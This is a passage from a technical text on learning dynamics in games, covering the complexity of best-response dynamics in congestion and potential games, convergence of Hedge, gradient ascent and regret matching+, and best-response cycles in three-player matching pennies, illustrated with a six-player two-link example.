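The Max-Cut game from the previous section, in which each node of a graph picks a side, shows how weights can lead to long runs. Without weights, the number of edges between the two sides is a potential. Each move raises it by at least 1, so the dynamics stops after at most as many moves as the graph has edges. If the edges have weights, a node earns the total weight of its edges to the other side, and the potential is the total weight of all edges between the sides. A weight with 50 binary digits can be as large as 10¹⁵, so the dynamics can take a very large number of moves if each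 one raises the potential only slightly.

Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004), in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, so the difficulty is not limited to best-response dynamics. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a local optimum when it is possible, in polynomial time, to find a starting solution, compute a solution's value, and either improve the solution by a local change or confirm that no local change helps. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in PLS. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, though with less confidence than they have in P ≠ NP.

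Their simplest proof starts from a logic problem that was already known to be PLS-complete. An instance has true-or-false variables and weighted clauses of up to three variables each, and a clause counts as satisfied unless all its variables have the same value. The task is to find an assignment whose satisfied weight no single flip can increase. The proof turns this into a congestion game in which an action is a set of resources and its cost is the sum of their costs:

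- Each variable becomes a player.
- Each three-variable clause of weight w becomes two resources, both of which are free for up to two users and cost each user w when there are three.
- A player's two actions are to use the first resource of every clause that contains the variable, or the second resource of each.

Three players use the same resource exactly when their clause is unsatisfied. When a player switches actions, their cost therefore changes by the same amount as the total weight of unsatisfied clauses, so the pure Nash equilibria are the local optima of the logic problem. Players have only two actions each, so the hardness comes from the number of players and the range of the weights. The hardness also depends on the game having a short description. If the input were the full payoff table, with an entry for each of the kⁿ joint actions, an algorithm could check every entry in time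 polynomial in the table's size.

Fabrikant and colleagues also found games with starting points from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and it means that even a clever choice of who moves next can't avoid the long sequences. It is harder still to find an equilibrium that the dynamics can reach from a given starting point. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

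Equilibria are easier to find in congestion games where all players travel through a network from the same origin to the same destination. Fabrikant and colleagues find one in polynomial time by minimising the potential directly. They replace each link with n parallel links that carry one player each, with costs equal to the original link's cost at load 1, load 2 and so on, and then compute the cheapest way to send all n players through. In the link game, the parallel links cost 1 to 6 for A and 2, 4, …, 12 for B. The six cheapest cost 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, which add up to the minimum potential of 16, and four of them are for A. This algorithm is centralised, and it gives no guarantee about how fast best-response dynamics would reach an equilibrium.

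When each player uses exactly one of m links, the dynamics itself is fast. Whether a move is improving depends only on the order of the costs, and there are at most nm different costs, one for each link and load. Replacing each cost with its rank among them preserves every player's preferences and makes the potential a whole number no larger than n²m that falls by at least 1 per move. For the link game, this allows at most 72 moves. According to *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020), Ackermann and colleagues extended the polynomial bound to games in which each player's actions are the bases of a matroid, a structure that generalises the spanning trees of a graph. They also showed that finding an equilibrium in network congestion games stays PLS-complete when the costs are linear.

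### Why the fast and slow results agree

The n/ε bound holds in every potential game, including the PLS-complete ones. But guaranteeing an exact equilibrium requires ε to be smaller than the smallest possible gain. In a game with 100 players and whole-number weights up to 2⁵⁰, a gain of one unit is less than 10⁻¹⁵ after rescaling to the 0-to-1 range, so n/ε exceeds 10¹⁷. Anagnostides and colleagues, in their paper on lower bounds for potential games, draw the same distinction for Nash equilibria in general. Computing them in potential games is probably intractable when ε is exponentially small but manageable when 1/ε is polynomial.

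Results for relative tolerances look less consistent at first. Here a player moves only if the move cuts their own cost by more than a fraction ρ. Chien and Sinclair (2011), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, studied symmetric congestion games, in which all players have the same actions. They assumed bounded jumps, meaning that one extra user raises a resource's cost by at most a factor α. If the player with the largest relative gain always moves, the dynamics stops after at most about

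(nα/ρ) · ln(nC)

moves, where costs are whole numbers and C is the highest cost any player can have.

The proof first shows that the mover's cost is at least 1/α of any other player's. Suppose player i moves and its cost changes from cᵢ to c′. Any other player j could have chosen the same new action, at a cost of at most αc′. Player j's relative gain would have been no larger than i's, so αc′/cⱼ ≥ c′/cᵢ, and therefore cⱼ ≤ αcᵢ. The potential is at most the sum of all costs, which is at most nαcᵢ. A move that cuts cᵢ by more than a fraction ρ therefore cuts the potential by more than a fraction ρ/(nα). The potential starts at nC or less and can't fall below 1, which gives the logarithm in the bound on the number of moves.

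In the link game, α = 2 and C = 12, so the bound is about 513 moves for ρ = 0.1. This is far more than the four moves the dynamics can actually take, but the bound grows only polynomially with the number of players.

Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that symmetry is essential. In general congestion games, finding a state in which no player can cut their cost by a given factor is PLS-complete for any polynomial-time computable factor above 1. Some games have starting points from which every sequence of such improvements is exponentially long, even with bounded jumps.

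This is consistent with the n/ε bound because low-cost players matter more under a relative tolerance than under an absolute one. Suppose one player has a cost of 2 and could reduce it to 1, while the others have costs of a million. On the 0-to-1 scale, the possible gain is about 10⁻⁶, well within an absolute tolerance of 0.01. But it would halve the player's cost, which exceeds a relative tolerance of 10%. An asymmetric game can contain long chains of players at very different cost levels, and all of them have to stop moving. In a symmetric game with bounded jumps, a high-cost player can copy a low-cost player's move, so players who move can't have costs far below everyone else's.

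For the same reason, approximately minimizing the potential isn't enough. As Fabrikant and colleagues point out, the potential can be close to its minimum while a player is still far from a best response.

The fast convergence result also has a limitation, because it measures gains relative to the mover's cost. Chien and Sinclair show that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete even in symmetric games with α = 2, while the dynamics reaches a relative approximation in those same games after on the order of n/ρ moves. But their construction adds large constants to the costs, which leave the exact equilibria unchanged and make every gain a smaller percentage of the mover's cost. States that were far from equilibrium in the original game can therefore count as approximate equilibria in the new one. An absolute tolerance, measured in the original units of cost, doesn't have this problem.

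### Who moves next

The n/ε bound counts moves, so it holds for any choice of mover, but the work needed to find the next mover varies:

- **Largest gain.** Someone must compute nk payoffs before every move, or about n²k/ε over the whole run.
- **Fixed order.** Each player computes k payoffs when their turn comes and passes if the gain is too small. Up to n turns may go by per move, so the worst-case total is again about n²k/ε.
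- **Random order.** While some player still wants to move, each draw picks such a player with probability at least 1/n. The expected number of turns before an ε-equilibrium is at most n²/ε.

The largest-gain rule is not always the fastest in practice. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) examines a game in which the nodes of a network choose communities. It compares a rule that always moves the node with the largest gain to one that accepts any improving move. Each rule is faster on some instances. A move with a large immediate gain can lead to a state from which many more moves are needed.

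The symmetric-game bound of Chien and Sinclair also holds when the mover is the player with the largest absolute gain, or the player with the highest current cost among those who want to move. If an adversary sets the order but must give every player a turn within every T steps, convergence still takes polynomial time, at most about T · n(α + 1)/(ρ(1 − ρ)) · ln(nC). The time also stays polynomial if a fixed number of resources violate the bounded-jump condition, but the exponent in the bound doubles with each one.

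Players can also have different tolerances. When the player with the largest relative gain moves at each step, a player with tolerance ρᵢ wants to move in at most about (nα/ρᵢ) · ln(nC) steps, however small the other players' tolerances are (the exact bound also has a factor that grows as any player's tolerance approaches 1). But these steps may come very late. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which a tolerant player has no reason to move until the others, who respond to every gain, have finished an exponentially long sequence of moves.

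With a continuum of actions, the dynamics may approach an equilibrium without reaching it. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study players who choose an effort between 0 and 1 and benefit from their neighbours' efforts. A player's best response is 1 minus δ times the neighbours' total effort, or 0 if that is negative. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−(1 + δλ)) per round of n turns, where λ is the lowest (negative) eigenvalue of the network connecting the active players.

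For four players in a ring, λ = −2, and at δ = 0.49 the distance shrinks by only about 2% per round. A star with one centre and four leaves has the same lowest eigenvalue but converges quickly at that δ, because the centre's effort drops to 0 and the leaves then have no active neighbours to react to. In simulations, Misiak and Dziubiński also found delays when a player stays inactive until the rest of the network has almost settled and then becomes active, which sets off further adjustments.

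### When everyone moves at once

The termination proof requires players to move one at a time. As the first section showed, six players in the link game who start on A and best-respond simultaneously all switch to B, then all switch back to A, and repeat this forever.

Costs alternate between 6 and 12, for an average of 9. A player who had stayed on A throughout would have had a cost of 6 in one round and 1 in the next, for an average of 3.5. The CCE gap of average play therefore approaches 5.5, or 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and more rounds don't reduce it. Each switch from A to B would have lowered the potential by 4 if made alone, but all six together raise it from 21 to 42.

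When players update simultaneously, best-response dynamics can cycle even if the players have identical interests. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same side of a corridor and 0 otherwise. If they start on different sides, each player's best response is to switch, so both switch every round and get 0 forever.

A simple remedy is to have each player who wants to move do so only with some probability, independently of the others. There is then always a chance that exactly one player moves, so play eventually follows an improving path to a pure equilibrium, though this may take a long time. In the link game, if everyone is on A and each player switches with probability 1/3, there is a 0.33 chance that exactly two switch, which produces an equilibrium in one step. The section on measured comparisons covers how well simultaneous moves work in randomly drawn potential games.

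Players can also move together in small steps. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, study a continuous-time version in which every player's mixed strategy moves steadily towards a current best response:

dx/dt = BR(x) − x.

Fictitious play is a discrete approximation of continuous-time best-response dynamics. "On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games" proves that in almost every potential game, and from almost every starting point, the continuous dynamics converge to a pure Nash equilibrium, and the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks exponentially. The constant in this bound can depend on the game and the starting point, so the result doesn't imply that a pure equilibrium can be found quickly in the potential games where finding one is PLS-complete.

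The link game shows why the theorem includes the qualifier "almost every". If all six players start on A, they shift towards B together, with equal probabilities, until each chooses A with probability 11/15. They are then indifferent between A and B and can stay at this mixed equilibrium. Almost any starting point at which the players' probabilities differ leads to a four–two split instead.

### Local optima and trembling hands

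Best-response dynamics stops at a local optimum of the potential, where no player can improve it by moving alone. The course slides *Dynamics and Equilibria* (2026) say the dynamics converges to "a minimizer of the potential", which is correct only if "minimizer" means a local one. The global optimum can be much better. Suppose all players get 1 if everyone chooses X, 0.01 if everyone chooses Y, and 0 otherwise. If everyone starts on Y, the dynamics stops at once, with a Nash gap of zero and 1% of the achievable payoff. Neither the Nash gap nor the CCE gap can reveal this failure, because both measure only what one player could gain by deviating alone. Running the dynamics from several random starts and keeping the best result often helps, but doesn't guarantee finding the global optimum.

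In some poor equilibria, players keep their actions only because they are indifferent. Suppose there are two players and the payoff for Y is 0 instead of 0.01. Both choosing Y is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But X is strictly better if there is any chance that the other player will choose X by mistake. Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, from 1975, excludes such cases. It is a limit, as τ goes to zero, of equilibria of games in which players must give every action at least a small probability τ. Perturbed best-response dynamics applies the same idea to each move. Players choose the best action against opponents who tremble with an arbitrarily small τ, so the trembles matter only when actions would otherwise tie.

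In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) found that this small change can make the dynamics exponentially faster. They start from a weighted Max-Cut game, written so that all players have the same payoff, and add two players who each choose d or e. If at least one of them chooses d, the Max-Cut game goes on as usual. If both choose e, everyone gets a large reward plus a bonus for each player on the left side of the cut.

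When both extra players start on d, neither gains by switching alone, so plain best-response dynamics must play out the Max-Cut game, which can take exponentially many moves. With trembles, each extra player has a small chance of getting the large reward, so it switches to e. Everyone else then moves to the left side, and the dynamics end after polynomially many moves from any starting point.

Trembles can also slow the dynamics down. In a second construction, three players vote on the side of each Max-Cut node, and there is a small penalty when two or more of these groups are not unanimous. Plain best responses quickly make almost every group unanimous. They then stop at an equilibrium, even if the cut could still be improved, because one voter can't overturn a unanimous group. With trembles, a single vote might be decisive, so the players keep improving the cut, which can take exponentially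 many moves.

Adding trembles doesn't make the problem easier in general. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium of a potential game is PLS-complete, as is finding a pure Nash equilibrium. In symmetric matroid congestion games, which include the link game, perturbed best responses take only polynomially many moves. But checking the result can be harder than for Nash equilibria. Computing the Nash gap takes nk payoff evaluations, whereas deciding whether a given pure joint action is a perfect equilibrium is NP-hard, even with three players who have identical interests.

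Perfect equilibria can be far better than the worst Nash equilibrium, as in the example with payoffs of 1 and 0, but they can still be poor. If the payoff for Y is 0.01 again, a player who switches alone from Y does strictly worse. Small trembles don't change this, so the bad equilibrium is perfect. In congestion games whose costs are polynomials of degree d, the price of anarchy for pure perfect equilibria grows at least as fast as d raised to a constant multiple of d.

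## Hedge in cooperative and potential games

Hedge players all update in the same round. Simultaneous updates can make best-response dynamics cycle even in a potential game, but Hedge avoids this when the step size is small. Each player then shifts so little probability per round that the players' changes hardly interfere with one another, and the potential rises every round. However, it can rise so slowly that Hedge takes exponentially many rounds to get near a Nash equilibrium, even in games where best-response dynamics needs only a few moves.

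### Why small steps raise the potential

In their 2026 paper on lower bounds, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the potential rises. They do this by comparing each player's gain with how much the players interfere with one another. Let dᵢ be the sum of the absolute changes in player i's probabilities in one round, and let Φ be the expected potential when players draw their actions independently.

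1. If player i alone updated, that player's payoff, and so Φ, would rise by at least dᵢ²/η. The smaller η is, the larger the payoff advantage needed to move a player a given distance.
2. When everyone updates together, the change in Φ can fall short of the sum of these separate gains by at most (L/2) · (d₁² + … + dₙ²). The smoothness constant L measures how strongly payoffs react when other players change their strategies.
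3. If η ≤ 1/L, the gains are at least twice the possible shortfall, so Φ rises by at least (d₁² + … + dₙ²)/(2η).

With payoffs between 0 and 1, L is at most (n − 1)/2, so a step size of 2/(n − 1) is always small enough. If players take turns, their moves don't interfere, so Φ never falls, whatever the step size.

Since Φ can't rise forever, the players' movements must shrink toward zero, but this can happen far from an equilibrium. In one round, Hedge changes the probability of action a by roughly η · p(a) · (v(a) − v(p)), so the probability of an excellent action hardly changes if it is tiny. Suppose a player with η = 0.1 gets 1 from the first of two actions and 0 from the second for 100 rounds. The second action's probability drops to about 0.000045. If the payoffs then swap, its probability rises to only 0.00005 after one round and takes 100 rounds to get back to one half.

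If play converges and every action started with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium, because an action that stayed better than the player's current mixture would keep gaining probability.

### Hedge in the link game

Dividing the link game's costs by 12 puts them between 0 and 1. In this example, all six players start with even odds and use η = 1. When everyone chooses A with probability p, the expected cost in the original units is 1 + 5p on A and 12 − 10p on B. Each round therefore adds η(11 − 15p)/12 to the log odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)).

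Each player's probability of choosing A rises from 0.5 to 0.572, 0.621 and 0.653, and reaches 0.721 in round ten. It tends to 11/15, or about 0.733, where the two links have the same expected cost. This is the mixed equilibrium from the first section, where each player's average cost is 4.67, compared with 4 at a pure equilibrium. The expected potential falls from 20.25 towards 17.8, which is still above its value of 16 at the pure equilibria. Players who start with the same probabilities and see the same costs continue to have the same probabilities. They therefore can't settle on a pure equilibrium, because none in this game has all six players choosing the same link.

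Small differences between the players change the outcome. Of two players, the one more likely to choose A faces slightly less competition there, because a player's own choice doesn't count as competition. Each round therefore widens the gap between their log odds of choosing A by η/4 times the difference in their probabilities of choosing it. Near the mixed equilibrium, with η = 1, small gaps grow by about 5% a round, or a hundredfold in 96 rounds.

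If all six players start with different probabilities and play settles down, it must settle on a pure equilibrium. The gaps never shrink, so no two players can both keep randomising. One player can't keep randomising alone, because that player would be indifferent only if the number of others on A were 11/3, which isn't a whole number. The two players who start with the lowest probabilities of playing A end up on B.

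Convergence also depends on the step size η. Near 11/15, each round multiplies the shared probability's distance from that point by 1 − 0.244η. At η = 1 the distance shrinks by 24% a round, but above η ≈ 8.2 each round overshoots the point and lands farther away than it started. At η = 10, six identical players end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.93, at an average cost of about 5.3. The smoothness argument guarantees progress in this game only up to η = 3.2, so its bound is somewhat conservative.

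### Which equilibria Hedge reaches

Robert Kleinberg, Georgios Piliouras and Éva Tardos proved in 2009 that Hedge typically ends at pure equilibria in congestion games. Their players draw actions at random and use a small step size. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) summarises the method, which approximates this random process by the replicator dynamic:

dp(a)/dt = p(a) · (v(a) − v(p)).

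Along this path, Φ rises at a rate equal to the sum, over players, of the variance of each player's payoffs under that player's own mixture. Φ stops rising only when every player is indifferent among the actions they still use. Many of these resting points are unstable, including the mixed equilibrium of the link game.

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos showed that stable equilibria must be weakly stable. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) defines a Nash equilibrium as weakly stable if, whenever one randomising player switches to a single action, every other randomising player stays indifferent. The link game's mixed equilibrium is not weakly stable. If one player settles on A, the others' expected costs are 4.93 on A and 4.13 on B, so they are no longer indifferent.

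Every pure equilibrium is weakly stable, since nobody randomises. In almost all congestion games, only pure equilibria are weakly stable, so Hedge reaches a pure equilibrium with high probability. The exceptions are games with coincidental ties in their costs, which a small random change to the costs would remove. The players' random draws also create the small differences needed to leave a shared path like the one above.

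*Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* also shows that in linear congestion games, which include the link game, the replicator dynamic converges to a single equilibrium rather than drifting forever along a connected set of equilibria.

Chen and Lu (2016) point out in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* that a general no-regret guarantee allows any CCE, including the worst, while Hedge with small steps selects from a smaller and often more efficient set. In the link game, this lowers the worst possible average cost from 4.67 to 4.

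A pure equilibrium can be a poor local optimum. Suppose two players with actions X, Y and Z each get 1 if both choose X, 0.6 if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If both start Hedge with equal weights on the three actions, X initially averages 0.33, while Y and Z each average 0.4. Hedge therefore moves away from X, and each player ends up with 0.6 instead of 1.

Such traps disappear with a continuum of tiny players, because the potential of a congestion game is then convex when costs rise with load, so every local optimum is global. Chen and Lu prove that a family of methods including Hedge converges quickly to an approximate equilibrium in this setting, even if players use different step sizes. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves convergence for Hedge with decreasing step sizes. It also does no harm here if all players mix with the same probabilities. If six units of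 traffic consist of countless small drivers who each choose A with probability 2/3, the loads are almost exactly four and two, and each driver's cost is 4.

### Cycles and chaos

Overshooting at large step sizes can be complicated even with two players and two links. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies a game in which each player's loss is half the number of players on the chosen link. It sets the step size to η = 10 in the notation used here and starts both players with the same probability of choosing the first link.

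For almost every such starting point, the two players end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.145 and 0.855. When the first link is overcrowded, both players shift so much probability to the second that it becomes just as overcrowded. Each player's expected cost is 0.876 in every round, compared with an average of 0.75 for always using one link. The CCE gap of average play therefore approaches 0.126, and running Hedge for longer doesn't reduce it.

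In their second game, a user's cost is 0.25 times the number of users on the link if they choose the first link, and 0.35 times that number if they choose the second. With η = 40, Palaiopanos and colleagues found a cycle of length three. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a continuous process on an interval with such a cycle has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points from which it never settles into a cycle. The paths from any two of these points keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating.

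These examples rely on the players being identical. In the half-load game, any difference between the players' log odds grows every round, by a factor of about 2.2 near the two-step cycle. Players who start slightly apart soon end up on different links, which is a pure equilibrium. So a large step size removes the guarantee of convergence, but these results don't show that most runs with a large step size cycle.

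The linear version of multiplicative weights avoids this problem. It multiplies each probability by 1 − ηc(a), where c(a) is the action's expected cost, and then renormalises. For small steps this is almost the same as Hedge, since exp(−ηc) ≈ 1 − ηc. Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that the linear update lowers the expected potential in every round of every congestion game until play reaches a resting point. This holds for any number of players, even if their step sizes differ, as long as every factor 1 − ηc(a) stays positive. If the resting points are isolated and every action starts with a positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

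Their proof uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and John Eagon published in 1967. It applies to any polynomial in the players' probabilities whose coefficients are all non-negative. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, then renormalising each player's probabilities, increases the polynomial's value unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues subtract the expected potential from a constant and write the difference as a polynomial of this kind, with partial derivatives 1/η − c(a). Multiplying by these derivatives and renormalising gives exactly the linear update. The same inequality underlies the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way of fitting hidden Markov models to data.

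In the half-load game, with almost the largest step size allowed, the linear update brings two identical players to the mixed equilibrium. It therefore fixes the overshooting, but players who start with the same strategy still have matching strategies at every later step.

### Why Hedge can take exponentially long

Chen and Lu bound the number of rounds for a continuum of tiny players, but the convergence results above for finitely many players come without such a bound. The inertia described above can make that number enormous, and fictitious play, the limit of Hedge for large η, shows how in a small game. In 2023, Ioannis Panageas, Nikolas Patris, Stratis Skoulakis and Volkan Cevher constructed a family of two-player games in which both players receive the same payoff. With four actions each, the payoffs are:

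| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The numbers from 1 to 7 form a spiral in which each number shares a row or column with the next. Best-response dynamics starting from the 1 reaches the 7 in six moves.

Fictitious play follows the same path. If players break ties by keeping their current action, it spends 1 round at payoff 1, then 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds at payoffs 2 through 6. It reaches payoff 7 only in round 1,026.

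When the players reach payoff 6, for example, the column player could get 7 by switching from column 2 to column 3. But column 2 has a total payoff of 845 from earlier rounds, while column 3 would have earned nothing in any of them. Column 3 gains only 1 per round on column 2, so the switch takes 846 rounds. Each stage adds to the lead that the next new action has to overcome, and the waiting times grow roughly like factorials.

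The problem does not show up in the CCE gap. Just before the last switch, either player would have earned only 3 more in total by playing the best fixed action throughout. The CCE gap of average play is therefore 3/1,025, or about 0.003, while the Nash gap of the current joint action is 1.

Hedge would do much better in this game if it started with equal probability on every action, because it would quickly find the 7. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore added a row and a column with large negative payoffs. With these additions, every action except the first has a very low expected payoff in round 1 against an opponent who plays every action equally often. Hedge then puts nearly all its probability on the start of the spiral.

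The proof also has to show that Hedge can't take a shortcut by mixing actions. Once an action has overtaken the previous favourite, Hedge takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/η to switch to it. The other player's next action is behind by an amount proportional to the length of the run so far, so it stays improbable until the switch is complete.

In two-player potential games with k actions each, Hedge can thus take at least 2^(ck log k) rounds, for some constant c > 0, to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε shrinks only polynomially with k. The result holds with step size 1 and with step sizes that shrink like 1/t^α for any α below 1. It also holds if another measure of evenness that treats all actions alike replaces entropy. Keeping payoffs between −1 and 1 requires polynomially many extra actions, but the number of rounds is still exponential in a power of the number of actions.

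With more players, fictitious play can be slower still. Anagnostides and colleagues consider n players with two actions each. Each joint action is then a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and moving along an edge changes one player's action. They use a "snake in the box", a path along the edges that never passes next to an earlier part of itself. For three players, one such path is 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Every player's payoff is the joint action's position on the path, or 0 if it is off the path.

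Such a path can include a constant fraction of all 2ⁿ corners. At each corner on the path, only one player can gain by switching, and only by moving to the next corner. Fictitious play takes at least (C · 2ⁿ)! rounds to reach the end, for some constant C > 0, which is doubly exponential in n. Best-response dynamics needs at most one move per corner. However, when payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, each step gains only about 1/2ⁿ, so this result concerns approximating equilibria extremely precisely.

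Anagnostides and colleagues also proved an upper bound for players who take turns and update lazily, meaning that a player adopts Hedge's proposed strategy only if it improves the current payoff by at least ε. As with best-response moves, the number of updates is at most the range of Φ divided by ε. Payoffs don't change between updates, so Hedge's low regret guarantees that it eventually proposes a large enough improvement. If an update happens in round T, the next one comes by about round T · (1 + P/ε), where P depends on the game. Multiplying these factors gives at most exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds to reach a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

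This bound holds for any no-regret algorithm, even though Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos had shown that such algorithms can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium at all in potential games. The proof also closely matches the spiral, because each wait in the spiral is a multiple of the total time before it.

### Gradient ascent and regret matching+

Methods that don't carry old losses forward avoid this delay. In projected gradient ascent, each player adds η times the latest payoff vector to the current probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid probability distribution. An action that keeps doing badly has probability 0, but its disadvantage doesn't keep growing.

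For the earlier player whose two actions swap payoffs after 100 rounds, gradient ascent with η = 0.1 shifts 0.05 of probability per round and reaches even odds 10 rounds after the swap, while Hedge takes 100. Gradient ascent would still take 10 rounds if the swap came after a million rounds.

In a 2022 paper on last-iterate convergence, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that gradient ascent and related methods reach an ε-Nash equilibrium of a potential game in O(1/ε²) rounds. Under these methods, unlike under Hedge, a player whose strategy changes little between rounds must be near a best response. The result does not cover Hedge because the slope of the entropy function that Hedge uses becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Replacing entropy is not enough to avoid the exponential lower bound, which also applies if a player projects the running total of all payoffs instead of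 projecting from the current strategy.

Regret matching+ is another fast method, and it needs no step size. Each player keeps a score r(a) for every action and plays actions with probabilities proportional to their scores. After each round, the score becomes

max(0, r(a) + v(a) − v(p)).

In the older regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, scores can go below zero, and actions with negative scores get probability 0. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) shows that on a version of the spiral game, regret matching can take k^Ω(k) rounds to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is because a good action's score may have to rise from far below zero before the action is played. Average play in the same games, however, becomes an ε-CCE after O(1/ε²) rounds.

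Regret matching+ reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in O(1/ε⁴) rounds if players take turns and update only when they could gain more than ε. The proof rests on two facts:

- If a player could gain g by best-responding, an update raises that player's payoff by at least g² divided by the sum of the new scores.
- After t rounds, the scores add up to at most k√t.

So in every round t before play reaches an ε-equilibrium, the potential Φ rises by at least ε²/(k√t). Over T rounds the total rise is at least ε²√T/k, and it can't exceed R, the range of Φ. T is therefore at most about (kR)²/ε⁴.

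Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization*, improved this to O(1/ε²) for the same method. They showed that scores can grow only when payoffs do. More exactly, the square root of the sum of squared scores rises by at most √(k − 1) times the payoff gained in the update. When players take turns in a potential game, all these gains together can't exceed R, so the scores stay bounded however long the run lasts. A player's regret never exceeds the largest score, so it stays bounded too. If all scores start at zero, the players need at most

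1 + √(k(k − 1)) · R²/ε²

full cycles of turns to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. In the link game with scaled costs, R is about 2.17. For ε = 0.01, the older bound is 1.9 billion cycles and the new one is about 66,000. Best-response dynamics with the same tolerance needs at most R/ε individual moves, which is 216 here. The case for regret matching+ therefore can't rest on speed in potential games alone.

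Less is known about simultaneous updates. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove a bound of O(1/ε⁸) rounds when all scores start at zero. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove a better bound, O(1/ε²), but only for symmetric games in which all players start with the same strategy. In the link game, players who start this way would again end at the mixed equilibrium, with a cost of 4.67 each.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

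So far, players have known the payoff that every action would have given them. But a driver usually knows only the travel time on the road they took. The standard remedy is to estimate the payoff of each action. The player divides the observed payoff by the probability of the chosen action and records 0 for all the others. These estimates are right on average but can be far off in a single round. For example, if an action has probability 0.01 and payoff 1, its estimate is 100 in the rounds when the player chooses it and 0 otherwise.

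Amélie Héliou, Johanne Cohen and Panayotis Mertikopoulos studied Hedge with this kind of feedback in 2017. They had players explore by giving every action at least a fixed minimum probability. Hedge then converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium in potential games without coincidental ties. If the minimum shrinks to zero at a suitable rate, Hedge converges to an exact equilibrium with probability 1. Their analysis requires step sizes that also shrink to zero, so that the noise in the estimates averages out.

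Chen and Lu argue that the usual estimates are too noisy for their proof, since a single bad estimate can push a player in almost the opposite direction from the correct one. They therefore divide time into episodes. Players keep their mixed strategies fixed during an episode, try each action often enough to average its costs, and update only at the end. This makes the updates reliable but slow, since an action with probability 0.05 needs about 2,000 rounds to be sampled 100 times. They prove that play converges quickly in congestion games. The result is close to an equilibrium in many natural cases, but in general the approximation error can be large.

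## Best-response dynamics when players' interests conflict

In a potential game, players who move one at a time never return to a joint action they have left. Without a potential, they may cycle through the same joint actions, either because the game has no pure equilibrium or because their moves never lead to one.

### Three players chasing one another

In a variant of matching pennies that James Jordan introduced in 1993, three players each choose heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games* (2024) cites this game as a classic sign of how difficult three-player games are.

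If players 1 and 2 both succeed, all three choices are the same and player 3 fails, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium. From HHH, best responses lead through six joint actions and back to the start:

| Joint action | Who fails | Best response leads to |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | Player 3 | HHT |
| HHT | Player 2 | HTT |
| HTT | Player 1 | TTT |
| TTT | Player 3 | TTH |
| TTH | Player 2 | THH |
| THH | Player 1 | HHH |

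In the other two joint actions, HTH and THT, everyone fails, and a move by any player leads into the cycle.

Only one player wants to move at each point in the cycle. In the long run, the players spend equal time at each of the six joint actions, whether they take turns in a fixed or random order. Each player fails at two of the six, so it succeeds 2/3 of the time.

This average play is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws one of the six joint actions at random and tells player 1 to play heads. The draw must have been HHH, HHT or HTT, and player 2 plays heads in two of these. Player 1 therefore succeeds with probability 2/3 by playing heads and 1/3 by switching to tails. The same is true for the other two players, and when the mediator says tails. A player who committed to one side in advance would succeed half the time, so the CCE gap is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6.

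In the game's only Nash equilibrium, all three players flip fair coins and succeed half the time. The cycle is better for everyone, and in a related game its total payoff can exceed the equilibrium's by any factor. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues study this related game in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*. Each of three players wants to differ from the previous one. With equal rewards, this is the game above with player 2's actions relabelled. They then raise the reward for playing tails against heads from 1 to M. Best responses still cycle through six joint actions, each with a total payoff of M + 1, the highest possible. The only Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 3M/(M + 1), always below 3. At M = 9, the totals are 10 for the cycle and 2.7 for the equilibrium.

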